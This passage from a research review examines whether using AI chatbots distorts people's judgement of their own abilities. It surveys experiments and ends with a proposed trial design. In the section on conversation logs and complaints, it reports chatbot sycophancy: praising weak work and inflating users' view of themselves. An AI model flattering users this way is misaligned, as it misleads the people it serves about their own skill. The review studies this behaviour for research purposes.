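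The gap between the groups may exist because Google preserved an overestimate people already had, rather than because it raised their opinion of themselves. People who answer trivia questions from memory discover how many they can't answer, while people who use Google don't. Which explanation is right makes little difference to someone about to take a quiz without Google, but it matters for repeated use, because if Google only keeps people's estimates from falling, those estimates won't keep rising.

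*Harder Than You Think* (Fisher and Oppenheimer, 2021) extended the claim to outside help in general and again reported that it led to overconfidence. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) found the original search effect again in four experiments, even when the comparison group read the same explanations without searching for them. Ferguson, McLean and Risko (2015) found an apparently opposite effect, in which people who could look up answers were less willing to answer from memory and felt that they knew less. But their participants still had the internet available, so they may have used a stricter standard for what counts as knowing.

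A chatbot could have a stronger effect than a search engine because it writes the answer as well as finding it. But in Fernandes and colleagues' first logic experiment, people's estimates of their unaided score didn't change. The experiment had no unaided test, so those estimates couldn't be checked for accuracy.

### Practising fractions with an assistant

The fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, run in August 2026, has all the parts a proper test needs. The 704 participants, all adults in the UK, practised ten problems, predicted how many of six new ones they would solve, and then tried those six without help, rating their confidence in each answer. One group practised without AI. The other four had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the complete answer only on request. Two of these four groups also got notes on how they were using the assistant, and two earned fewer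 points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

| Group | People | Expected score (of 6) | Actual score | Underestimate | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| AI only | 137 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| AI and notes | 144 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AI and points | 138 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AI, notes and points | 139 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

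All five groups did better than they expected. Maier and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in how far off their expectations were (*p* = 0.22) or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (*p* = 0.66). At first sight, practising with AI had no effect on self-assessment.

That conclusion is too strong. The test was for any difference among the five groups, so it was poorly suited to detecting a difference between the two that matter most here. The AI-only group underestimated itself by 0.40 questions less than the group without AI (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.78). This is one of ten possible pairwise comparisons and was chosen after the results were in, so it's weak evidence that AI had an effect. But the experiment can't exclude a shift towards overestimation of up to about three quarters of a question out of six, or 13 percentage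 points. It does make a much larger shift unlikely, as well as any notable shift towards underestimation.

About 0.25 of the 0.40-question difference came from higher predictions and 0.15 from lower scores, and either could be due to chance. During practice, the group with AI got 77% of the problems right, compared with 68% in the group without AI, which is equivalent to about half a question on a six-question test. If the AI group predicted higher scores because practice had gone well, they seem to have credited themselves with only about half of that advantage.

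Whatever caused the shift, it made people's average self-assessment more accurate, because they had been too modest to begin with.

The results for sensitivity are even weaker. Only 401 of the 704 people could be included, because the others got all six questions right or all six wrong. Each person's score is also very rough because it is based on only six answers. The AI-only group could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.14 worse to 0.04 better than the group without AI.

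This experiment might have found little even if assistants do distort self-assessment elsewhere. Everyone saw the correct solution after every practice problem, and such prompt, unambiguous feedback tends to improve calibration. They also knew that they wouldn't have the assistant for the test. And most of them did most of the work themselves. In the AI-only group, 31% never used the assistant, and people asked for the complete answer on only 18% of the problems. An office worker who has a chatbot draft every report and never gets feedback on their own attempts is in a very different position.

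### Telling people how they use the assistant

After each problem, a language model wrote a short note describing what the person had asked the assistant for, which parts of the method that had left them to practise, and one thing to notice on the next problem. People who got these notes asked for the complete answer on a smaller share of problems than people who had AI without notes, by about 5 percentage points. They also scored about 5 points higher on the unaided test, but this gain was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test and could be close to zero.

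Most of the change was in what people did after asking for a complete answer. They asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time without notes and 56% of the time with notes.

The notes didn't reliably improve people's predictions or their confidence ratings. This is unsurprising, because Maier and colleagues had instructed the model never to mention whether an answer was right, so people learned how they were working but not how well they were doing. In the first section's terms, the notes changed control but had no detectable effect on monitoring. A note that added "you solved two of the four problems you did alone" might well improve self-assessment more.

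Before practice began, participants in the experiment also rated their confidence that they could solve such problems without AI. Those with less confidence later requested more complete answers and scored lower on the test. In a survey of AI use outside the laboratory, heavy users would therefore report less confidence even if the assistant had not affected it.

### Catching confidence from a machine

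People seem to adopt an AI's level of confidence when the AI states it, which the fractions assistant didn't do. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people made 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI that gave a confidence level, and then another 40 alone. The AI served as an adviser, an equal partner, or the decision-maker with a human supervising it. People's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the AI's during the second block, and the shift partly persisted in the third. Telling people immediately whether each decision was correct weakened the effect.

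This is fairly direct evidence that the AI's influence carries over to people's confidence in their own answers, rather than just their confidence in the tool. Whether that harms their calibration depends on how confident they were to begin with. If someone is right 65% of the time and usually says "60%", moving halfway towards an AI that usually says "80%" would bring them to 70%. They would go from 5 points underconfident to 5 points overconfident. Someone who was right just as often but usually said "90%" would move to 85%, and so become slightly better calibrated. The earlier finding that an overly cautious AI improved people's calibration would make sense if overconfident people had copied its caution.

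People may also have copied the numbers without changing how they judged themselves. After 40 AI predictions with confidence levels such as 80% or 85%, those may seem like the normal numbers to give. Li and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which pairs of people working together drifted towards similar confidence levels, whatever their accuracy. A change in self-assessment should affect what people do, for instance by making them less likely to ask for help or more willing to bet on their answers, whereas a change in how they use the scale wouldn't. The third block also came in the same session, so the experiment didn't test whether the change in confidence would last until the next day.

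### Ten days without the chatbot

One experiment did test people after a delay. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, built a fact-checking chatbot and tested it on American adults, who judged whether news claims were supported, refuted or impossible to settle. One group got the system's verdict and sources, another explored the evidence with the system's help, and a third read unrelated news. A fourth group, recruited later, checked the claims themselves however they liked. About ten days later, the participants who came back judged claims without the system.

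| Group | Accuracy at first | Confidence at first (1–5) | Accuracy later, same claims | Confidence later (1–5) | Accuracy later, new claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict from the system | 84% | 4.43 | 58% | 3.73 | 61% |
| Exploring with the system | 84% | 4.38 | 58% | 3.77 | 59% |
| Unrelated news | 59% | 3.80 | 49% | 3.85 | 61% |
| Own search | 73% | 4.00 | – | 4.30 | 77% |

At first, both groups that had used the system were much more confident than the news readers, and this was justified because they were also far more accurate. Ten days later, their confidence had fallen to the news readers' level or just below it, but they were still somewhat more accurate on the claims they had seen before. This is the opposite of what one would fear, which is that confidence would outlast accuracy.

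Participants' confidence fell even though nobody had told them which claims were true, so outcome feedback can't explain the drop. The most likely explanation is that they forgot the verdicts and could tell that they had.

This limits what the result shows about self-assessment. A person who had used the system could have lost confidence in an answer they no longer remembered and still believed that they had become a skilled fact-checker. Confidence on the new claims would be more informative about that belief, but Churina and colleagues measured the first three groups' later confidence only on the repeated claims. And because the confidence scale had no percentages, it's impossible to say whether any group was overconfident.

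The group that did its own searching performed best on the new claims by a wide margin, and it was also the most confident. Unaided practice may have built both skill and justified confidence, but people weren't randomly assigned to that group, and only 46% of its members came back, compared with 67–75% of the others. Those who had enjoyed the task or done well at it may have been more willing to return.

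### More confidence and lower quiz scores

A small study of computer science students seems to show the combination that people worry about. In *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support*, Yong, Estey and Nacenta (2026) followed 12 students through three sessions of about 90 minutes, each on a different algorithms topic. In each session, the students watched a lecture, did a programming exercise with one kind of support, and took a quiz without it. They filled in a questionnaire about their confidence with algorithms at the start and again after the quiz.

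| Support during the exercise | Quiz score (of 10) | Rise in confidence (133-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Interactive visualization | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot | 4.4 | 8.8 |

The students learned least with the chatbot, and the evidence for that is quite good for such a small group. The study's statistical model gives a 97% probability that the tutor led to higher scores than the chatbot did, and a 96% probability that the visualization did. The chatbot also raised students' confidence more than the tutor did, which Yong and colleagues call alarming.

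The evidence for that second half is much weaker. Its estimated probability is 82%, which the paper classes as inconclusive. Confidence rose most with the visualization, whose users did almost as well on the quiz as those with the tutor. Confidence rose in all but four of the 35 sessions, as one would expect after a student spends an hour and a half on a topic. There was no session without support, so we can't tell whether the chatbot added anything to a rise that would have happened anyway. The size of any rise is also hard to interpret because the first questionnaire offered five options per question and the second offered seven.

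Students also didn't estimate their quiz scores on the questionnaire. They answered questions about their confidence with algorithms in general, so a student could gain confidence and still correctly expect to score 4 out of 10. Some seem to have understood their situation well. One student, after failing to find an error, had the chatbot write a whole function and apologized to the researcher for not learning anything. Students who used the chatbot more also gained less confidence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they took credit for its work. But students chose how much to use it, so struggling could have caused both the heavier use and the smaller gain in confidence.

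### When people lose skill or give up

Several larger experiments removed the assistant to see what people could do without it, and people often cite the results in arguments about overconfidence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set, in which 1,222 people worked on fractions or reading questions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning before the last three questions. Everyone could skip questions, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

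| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / without AI | Skipped: after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer questions in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. The gap in the first experiment is probably exaggerated. Liu and colleagues dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could stay in by getting the answers from GPT-5. Only 6 people were dropped from the AI group, compared with 43 from the other. When the second experiment screened people with a test before practice instead, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

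In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the final questions, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain some of the gap.

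Liu and colleagues never asked people how well they thought they would do, so these results don't show that anyone misjudged their ability. The researchers suggest that people who don't struggle through problems never learn what they are capable of, but they didn't test this possible explanation. Skipping a question isn't clear evidence of misjudgment either. A person might skip it because they have lost faith in their ability, are annoyed that the help has gone, or correctly see that they can't solve it.

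In the second experiment, people without AI solved an average of 2.3 of the last three problems, and people who had used AI solved 2.1. Asking participants beforehand how many they expected to solve would have shown whether the AI group knew it had lost some skill. If both groups had expected 2.3, the AI group would not have noticed the loss and would have had no reason to practise more. If the AI group had expected 2.1, it would have known about the loss and could have decided to practise.

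A smaller experiment on programmers has the same limitation. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly gave AI to some of 52 software developers during a learning task, and those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it. Those who had handed the work over to the AI scored lowest. This is evidence that they learned less, but showing that they misjudged how much they had learned would require comparing their test scores with their own estimates of those scores.

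People don't always do worse once the assistant is gone. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, with or without a GPT-4.1 assistant. The assistant improved less-educated participants' answers by 1.24 standard deviations and more-educated participants' answers by 0.83. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without help. Less-educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who hadn't (0.17 standard deviations), while more-educated participants showed no reliable difference.

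This test was easier than Liu and colleagues' final problems, because participants had to explain a problem they had just worked on and could do so by remembering what the assistant had told them. The researchers therefore describe the gains as carrying over and avoid calling them learning.

Their results also show where self-assessment would be most likely to go wrong. Among people with access to the assistant, those who got a lot of help and spent little time on the task wrote emails nearly 2 standard deviations better than those who got little help and spent little time. On the questions afterwards, they were ahead by only 0.07. People who got a lot of help but spent longer on the task wrote equally good emails and were ahead by 0.73 on the questions. Anyone in the first group who judged their understanding of the problem by the quality of their email would have greatly overestimated it.

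It's unclear whether they judged it that way. People with the assistant were about 7 percentage points more likely to call the task easy, and according to the fluency account, people mistake that feeling of ease for understanding. But Cruces and colleagues did not plan to measure how participants rated their own performance, so a person who found the task easy may still have known that the assistant had done most of it.

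## Studies that follow people for weeks or months

Most experiments so far have lasted an hour or less, which gives people little time to change how they see themselves. Studies of longer use are scarce. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers on how digital technology might harm thinking. Only 21 of them dealt with AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review's keyword searches ended in August 2025, and several longer studies have come out since. Most of these measured either people's performance or their opinions, and few compared the two.

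### A month of judging news with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, came close to tracking calibration over time. They recruited 105 adults in the US and UK to tell real news items from AI-generated fakes in three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each item was a headline with a picture. In each session, people judged four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them to change any wrong answers, and then judged them again. They then judged four new items without help. People also rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. Twenty-eight people dropped out and the researchers excluded ten more for failing attention checks, which left 67.

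The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people used it. But people did 15.3 points worse on the new items afterwards in the last session than in the first. They also did 6.8 points worse on the items they judged before talking to the chatbot, but that drop could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall after using the chatbot came partly from short-term dependence or fatigue. However, each fall has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way, and the two falls differ by only 8.5 points, so the evidence that people declined more after using the chatbot than before it is weak.

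Nearly all of the decline was in accuracy on the fake items. Accuracy on the real items barely changed, so people weren't simply calling more items real, which would have raised it. They may have become worse at spotting fakes, or the later fakes may have been harder to spot.

The study had no group without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused the decline. People may lose interest by their third 40-minute session. In the fact-checking experiment by Churina and colleagues, even people who had only read unrelated news were less accurate when they judged the same claims again ten days later. A drop in scores alone therefore doesn't show that repeated use does harm.

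The confidence ratings matter most for self-assessment, but the published analysis covers only accuracy. Accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points in a month. If people's confidence on those items stayed the same, their signed bias rose by the same amount, but if their confidence fell as much as their accuracy, they were no more overconfident than before. Rani and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could check. With up to 268 ratings per session for the new items, they could probably estimate the change in average bias about as precisely as the change in accuracy. Four items per session are too few to tell how well calibrated any one person was.

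The ratings may also be hard to interpret. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that converting a confidence slider to numbers between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a probability scale. In one conversation printed by Rani and colleagues, a participant called a photograph real with a confidence of 50. With two possible answers, that should mean a pure guess, but the participant then told the chatbot that they had thought the photograph was real. Such misunderstandings would distort the measured level of overconfidence more than its change over the month, provided that people used the scale the same way throughout.

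The paper makes one claim about self-knowledge, which is that 18 "progressive learners" reported better skills while their performance declined. These people were sceptical at first but later said that the AI had taught them to spot fakes. Rani and colleagues cite only the decline of the whole sample, so the 18 may have improved. The categories are also unreliable, because the paper uses the same remarks by one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

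People whom the chatbot asked about their confidence tended to be less accurate on fakes afterwards, when they worked without its help (correlation −0.42). This might worry anyone who hopes to improve calibration by having chatbots ask users how sure they are. However, the researchers tested many features of the conversations, so some strong correlations could arise by luck. The chatbot may also have asked about confidence more often when people were struggling.

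### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best-known field evidence on misjudging work with AI comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they knew well. They were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen portion of the tasks, and they took 19% longer when it was allowed. *IACDM* (2026), a paper on programming methods, reports that the programmers had predicted AI would make them 24% faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

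The programmers were clearly wrong about how AI affected their speed, but it is less clear which of their time estimates was wrong. Suppose a task takes a programmer 100 minutes alone and 119 minutes with AI, but the programmer thinks AI cut the time by 20%. They may know the task would take 100 minutes alone but believe it took only 80 with AI. Or they may know it took 119 minutes with AI but believe it would have taken about 149 alone. In the second case, the programmer underestimates their unaided ability, whereas people usually worry that AI will make users overestimate it.

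METR also had forecasts that the programmers made for each task before the random assignment. Comparing these with the actual times on tasks without AI could help separate the two errors.

Working both with and without AI barely corrected the programmers' belief that AI sped them up. They did each task only one way, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. A charity worker who writes every funding application with a chatbot has even less basis for comparison.

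The size of the slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found the same slowdown, but one method of accounting for the small number of programmers gave a confidence interval that just included zero. Even if AI had made no difference to their speed, the programmers would have been wrong to think it had made them 20% faster.

The result also applies to AI tools from early 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that the programmers who returned for a later study took 18% less time with late-2025 AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR warns that the true speed-up could be much higher among the programmers and tasks missing from the study. If the returning programmers still believed in a 20% speed-up, they would now be about right without having learned anything about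 how to judge their own work.

In a report on its May survey of AI use, METR (2026) called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, though it considers programmers' own estimates of their speed-up unreliable. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) similarly found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. It does not settle whether their estimates become more accurate as they spend more time working with AI.

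### When unaided performance falls

Some of the longest studies measured how well people performed without AI but don't show what those people believed about their performance. Trattner describes a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better in practice, but worse on a later unaided test, than students who had no AI. A version of the chatbot designed to guide students avoided most of this harm. The students with unrestricted access had reason to think they were doing well during practice, but we can't tell from their test scores whether they expected to do as well without the chatbot.

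*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. Because students started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes in scores between those who had started and those who hadn't yet.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% |
| Time spent on homework | −30% |
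| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% within six months |
| High-stakes entrance exams | −18% and −24%, in full only after about two years |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that about four in five long-term users showed signs of having AI do their homework. The estimates depend on the assumption that students who started using AI would otherwise have followed the same path as those who hadn't. If students started using AI because they were already struggling, some of the fall in exam scores would have happened anyway.

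The records cover scores and time spent on homework, so they can't be used to determine whether students misjudged their ability. Students who judged themselves by their homework would have thought they were improving. But all the students also took a closed-book exam every month, which is better feedback on unaided ability than most office workers get. Researchers could find out which results such students relied on by asking them to predict their next exam score. Those who relied on homework scores would predict higher marks even as their exam results fell.

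Doctors get less feedback of this kind. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in a study also described by Trattner, measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. The rate fell from 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so something other than AI may also have changed. The tool also analysed images rather than holding conversations. Still, the example shows how hard it can be to notice a decline in one's own skill.

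A doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out at the time, and the doctor's own detection rate is a poor guide over short periods. Suppose a doctor's true rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the doctor compared 100 examinations from before the fall with 100 from after it. The second batch would contain at least as many detections as the first nearly one time in five, so the doctor could study the figures carefully and still conclude that nothing had changed. We can't tell from detection rates alone whether the doctors in the study noticed their decline.

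### Questionnaires about one's own thinking

Several studies have asked people about their metacognition, but usually without testing whether their answers were accurate. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (Benazet i Montobbio, Rotter and Hernández-Leo, 2026) reports a study of 126 first-year engineering students in Barcelona who were taught how to learn with AI in a single two-hour session. One group heard a lecture, while the other heard a shorter version and did four exercises with Google's Gemini. Students filled in a questionnaire before the session, straight after it and five weeks later.

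At first, the hands-on group gained more in "knowledge of cognition", which includes knowing which ways of using AI help learning. Five weeks later, the groups had converged on this measure, but the hands-on group also reported better "regulation of cognition", meaning that they monitored and adjusted how they used AI. The lecture group did not show this increase, but an increase in only one group is weaker evidence than a reliable difference between the two. The study also had no group without a lesson, so five more weeks at university might explain the increase.

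The questionnaire measures what the paper calls students' "perceived understanding" of their own thinking, on a scale from 1 to 5. It can show that students feel better able to monitor themselves, but not that they are. This limit is especially serious for studying whether people misjudge themselves, because the answers are self-assessments. A student who overrates their judgement will probably do so on the questionnaire too. Another might learn during the session how easily AI can mislead them and give themselves a lower score, even though they have become better at monitoring.

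One of the hands-on exercises could have provided a better measure. Students got AI to solve a problem, copied the solution, did an unrelated task, and then tried a similar problem alone. The researchers could have asked students to predict how they would do on that last problem, then compared the predictions with the results.

In a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Trattner notes that such reports describe people's experiences and don't demonstrate a loss of skill. Putting in less effort may be sensible if the AI is reliable. The survey also covered confidence, but only a test of people's performance can show whether their confidence is justified.

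In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) compared participants' beliefs with their results. They surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and not all of the same people took part each time. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% in the first survey to 96% in the last. Each survey included four mathematical problems. On the hardest, 48% of the answers were correct, but participants' belief that the solutions were correct was about 35 percentage points higher.

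This gap doesn't show that months of AI use made people overconfident. According to the paper, the gap grew as the problems became harder, but people tend to be more overconfident on harder problems even without AI (the hard–easy effect). Participants were also judging ChatGPT's solutions, not how well they could have solved the problems alone. Only those who had used ChatGPT were supposed to answer that question, while the accuracy figure seems to include everyone's answers, so the two percentages may describe different people. With 23 participants, one person's answer changes a percentage by more than 4 points.

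### Conversation logs and complaints

Company records cover far more people than any experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025, according to The Decoder. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' view of reality, or lead them to value judgements or actions that weren't true to their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts the rate for distorted views of reality at 1 in 1,300, which would be about 1,150 conversations in the sample.

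These figures measure the risk in the conversations, not how users judge their own abilities. If a chatbot calls a weak draft brilliant, researchers usually can't tell from the log whether the writer believed it or how well they write alone. The low rate also isn't very reassuring, because someone who comes to overrate their writing after a chatbot has fixed their sentences for a year may never have had a conversation that looks alarming. And because the records cover only a single week, they can't show whether anyone's view of themselves changed with use.

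Users sometimes raise the problem themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. They estimated from keywords that about 140 of the 54,014 users (0.26%) were concerned that sycophancy gives people an inflated view of themselves. They found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the figure isn't the share of all ChatGPT users who have this concern.

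Complaints are a particularly poor way to count inflated self-assessments, because people who overrate themselves presumably think they are right. In the complaint that Noshin and colleagues present as an example, the writer says ChatGPT had convinced other people that they were geniuses.

Some users tested the chatbot for flattery by proposing bad business ideas to see whether it would object, or by pretending to be someone else. Such tests can help people judge how much to trust its praise, but they still have to work without the chatbot to find out how good they are.

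### No trial has yet put the parts together

No trial yet seems to have measured people's calibration at several points during repeated chatbot use and compared it with that of a group without a chatbot, although one could easily have gone unnoticed among the many preprints of 2026. The closest studies each lack something different.

| Study | AI use | Comparison group | What people judged | Unaided test |
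|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | Three sessions over four weeks | None | Their answers, but the analysis omits confidence | In every session |
| Churina and colleagues | One session | People who read unrelated news | Their answers, on a five-point scale | About ten days later |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations over three weeks | Neutral chatbot, or no chatbot | Themselves against the average person | None |
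| *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* | One block of AI forecasts | People who saw AI predictions without probabilities | Their forecasts | Before and after the AI block |

The last of these measured calibration most directly. Its 300 participants made forecasts before and after seeing an AI's, so the researchers could compare changes in calibration across three groups. But all three groups saw some kind of AI prediction, and the AI did not hold conversations. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had repeated conversations and a group without a chatbot, but the conversations were about personal choices. It therefore doesn't rule out that months of successful work with an assistant would change how people rate themselves.

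## Designing a longitudinal study that could detect harm

To find out whether repeated chatbot use harms self-assessment, researchers could give a randomly chosen group a chatbot, follow everyone in the study for weeks, and then test them all on new questions without help. Recruiting enough people would be the hard part.

### What the trial should estimate

The target is the difference between randomized groups in how much their signed bias changes. Researchers measure the bias on new questions that people answer alone, once at the start and once after a fixed period of use and a fixed break:

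effect = (final bias − initial bias) with the chatbot − (final bias − initial bias) without it

Suppose both groups start out 5 points overconfident, and ten weeks later the chatbot users are 9 points overconfident and the others 4. Overconfidence rose by 4 points in the first group and fell by 1 in the second, so the effect is 5 points. The final test has to use new questions because people might remember answers the chatbot gave them. It should also come after a break from the chatbot, because an inflated view of one's ability does less harm if it fades overnight than if it lasts.

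Trattner defines two similar measures for people who check facts with AI. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is the difference in later unaided accuracy between people who practised with AI and people who did something else. Tool-Removal Cost is the difference in accuracy with and without the tool right after practice. Despite its name, it measures only how much the tool helps at that moment, not lost skill.

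In Trattner's made-up example, people later get 70% right if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised alone and 60% if they didn't practise. The transfer effect is zero compared with practising alone but 10 points compared with not practising, so a study with only one comparison group could easily mislead.

Both quantities also work for calibration if signed bias replaces accuracy. The transfer effect is then the formula above, and the removal cost shows whether people lower their confidence enough when they lose the tool. Suppose chatbot users are 85% confident and 90% accurate with the tool, and 70% confident and 60% accurate without it. When the tool is removed, their accuracy falls by 30 points but their confidence falls by only 15, so they go from 5 points underconfident to 10 points overconfident.

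Since a rise in signed bias can make people who underrate themselves more accurate, researchers also have to report where each group began.

To measure how much performance drops when the tool is taken away, researchers have to randomise when it is available. In a study that Trattner describes as a cautionary example, 552 American adults practised checking health claims. The two groups that had practised with AI then judged four claims with it and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other. Because the claims with AI help always came first, tiredness could explain part of the fall.

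### Five groups

A trial could recruit adults who write at work, like our charity worker. In practice sessions, they would edit short workplace texts. In tests, they would see faulty sentences and choose a correction for each from four options. This task is narrower than real writing, but every answer is clearly right or wrong, which researchers need to calculate signed bias.

| Group | Practice sessions | Reason for including it |
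|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | Edit texts with a chatbot in its usual style | The use that people worry about |
| Assistant without praise | The same, but a second AI step removes praise from the replies | Isolates the effect of praise |
| Assistant with outcome feedback | The same as the ordinary assistant, but people learn whether each finished text was right | Shows whether results correct self-assessment |
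| Active practice | Edit the same texts without AI | Shows what people get from doing the work themselves |
| Unrelated activity | Number puzzles for the same length of time | Shows what happens without extra writing |

The main comparison should be between the ordinary assistant and active practice, because someone without a chatbot would still have to write. Researchers should commit to this comparison before seeing any data, since one of the ten possible comparisons may look striking by chance.

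The study needs its groups without AI, even though dropping them would save money. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The participants became slightly less lonely and also socialized less. Because everyone had a chatbot, holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

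Participants don't seem to find an unrelated activity harder to stick with than a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played word games, and both groups kept to their daily task about 6.6 days a week. Word games might improve people's writing, though, so number puzzles are a safer control activity here.

The feedback group learns how well its members write with the assistant, which may be a poor guide to how well they write alone. Feedback on unaided first attempts would probably help self-assessment more. But to keep the comparison fair, all three assistant groups would then have to make such attempts, and the group with the ordinary assistant would no longer be using it the way people ordinarily do.

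A more ambitious trial could test several levels of praise. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activations to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. They gave versions with different levels of eagerness to 2,028 British adults for four weeks, and people liked the moderately eager versions best. If praise also has its largest effect at a moderate level, a trial that compares only one level of praise with none could miss it.

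Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who talked to the AI once and came back a month later. Adding a sixth group like this would show whether two months of use have effects that a single session doesn't.

### The schedule

| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Predictions, then 40 unaided questions, then random assignment |
| 1–4 | Three 20-minute practice sessions a week |
| End of 4 | Predictions, then 40 unaided questions |
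| 5–8 | Three 20-minute practice sessions a week |
| End of 8 | Predictions, then 40 questions; the assistant groups have the chatbot for a random half of them |
| 9–10 | No sessions, and no AI for writing |
| End of 10 | Predictions, then 40 unaided questions |

The main result comes from the last test, in week 10, which follows a two-week washout, a break that gives short-lived effects time to fade. If the ordinary-assistant group is overconfident on the unaided questions in week 8 but no longer in week 10, the effect was temporary. The week 8 test also measures the effect of removing help, because questions are randomly assigned to come with or without it.

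Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days before the delayed test and adding later tests when the concern is repeated use at work or in education. A test after six months would be worth the money if enough participants were willing to come back.

Participants should not learn which test answers were right until the trial is over. Otherwise the tests would give every group outcome feedback, which tends to improve calibration.

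### Asking about three judgements

Before each test, researchers ask everyone for three numbers out of 40:

- How many of these questions will you get right on your own?
- How many would you get right with the chatbot?
- How many would the chatbot get right by itself?

Researchers can check the first prediction against the test results, the second against the assisted half of the week-8 test, and the third by running the same questions through the chatbot many times. People in the groups without AI should also make all three predictions, after a short description of the chatbot, so that every group goes through the same procedure.

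After each answer, participants state the chance that it is right, from 0 to 100%. The instructions should explain that a pure guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. Participants should also answer a few practice questions to confirm that they understand the scale, since at least one participant in the month-long news study seems to have misread it.

The wording of the rating question matters too. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) found that including the word "confident" in the question changed how people performed, even when the rating had nothing to do with the task. Rewording the question removed the effect. According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, research on this problem has focused on complex reasoning tasks, so the effect may be smaller for grammar. Asking for "the chance that your answer is right" is an easy way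 to avoid the word.

### Matching the questions

Four tests of 40 questions each require 160 questions, divided into four equally difficult lists. Researchers would first try the questions on people working without AI. With 100 answers to each question, they would know the average difficulty of a list to within about 1.5 percentage points.

They would then rotate the lists, so that each one appears equally often in each week. Suppose instead that everyone got the same list in week 10, and it was 10 points harder than the week 0 list. If confidence fell by only 4 points, every group would seem to have become 6 points more overconfident. Comparing the groups would cancel this out, but the change within any one group would be hard to interpret.

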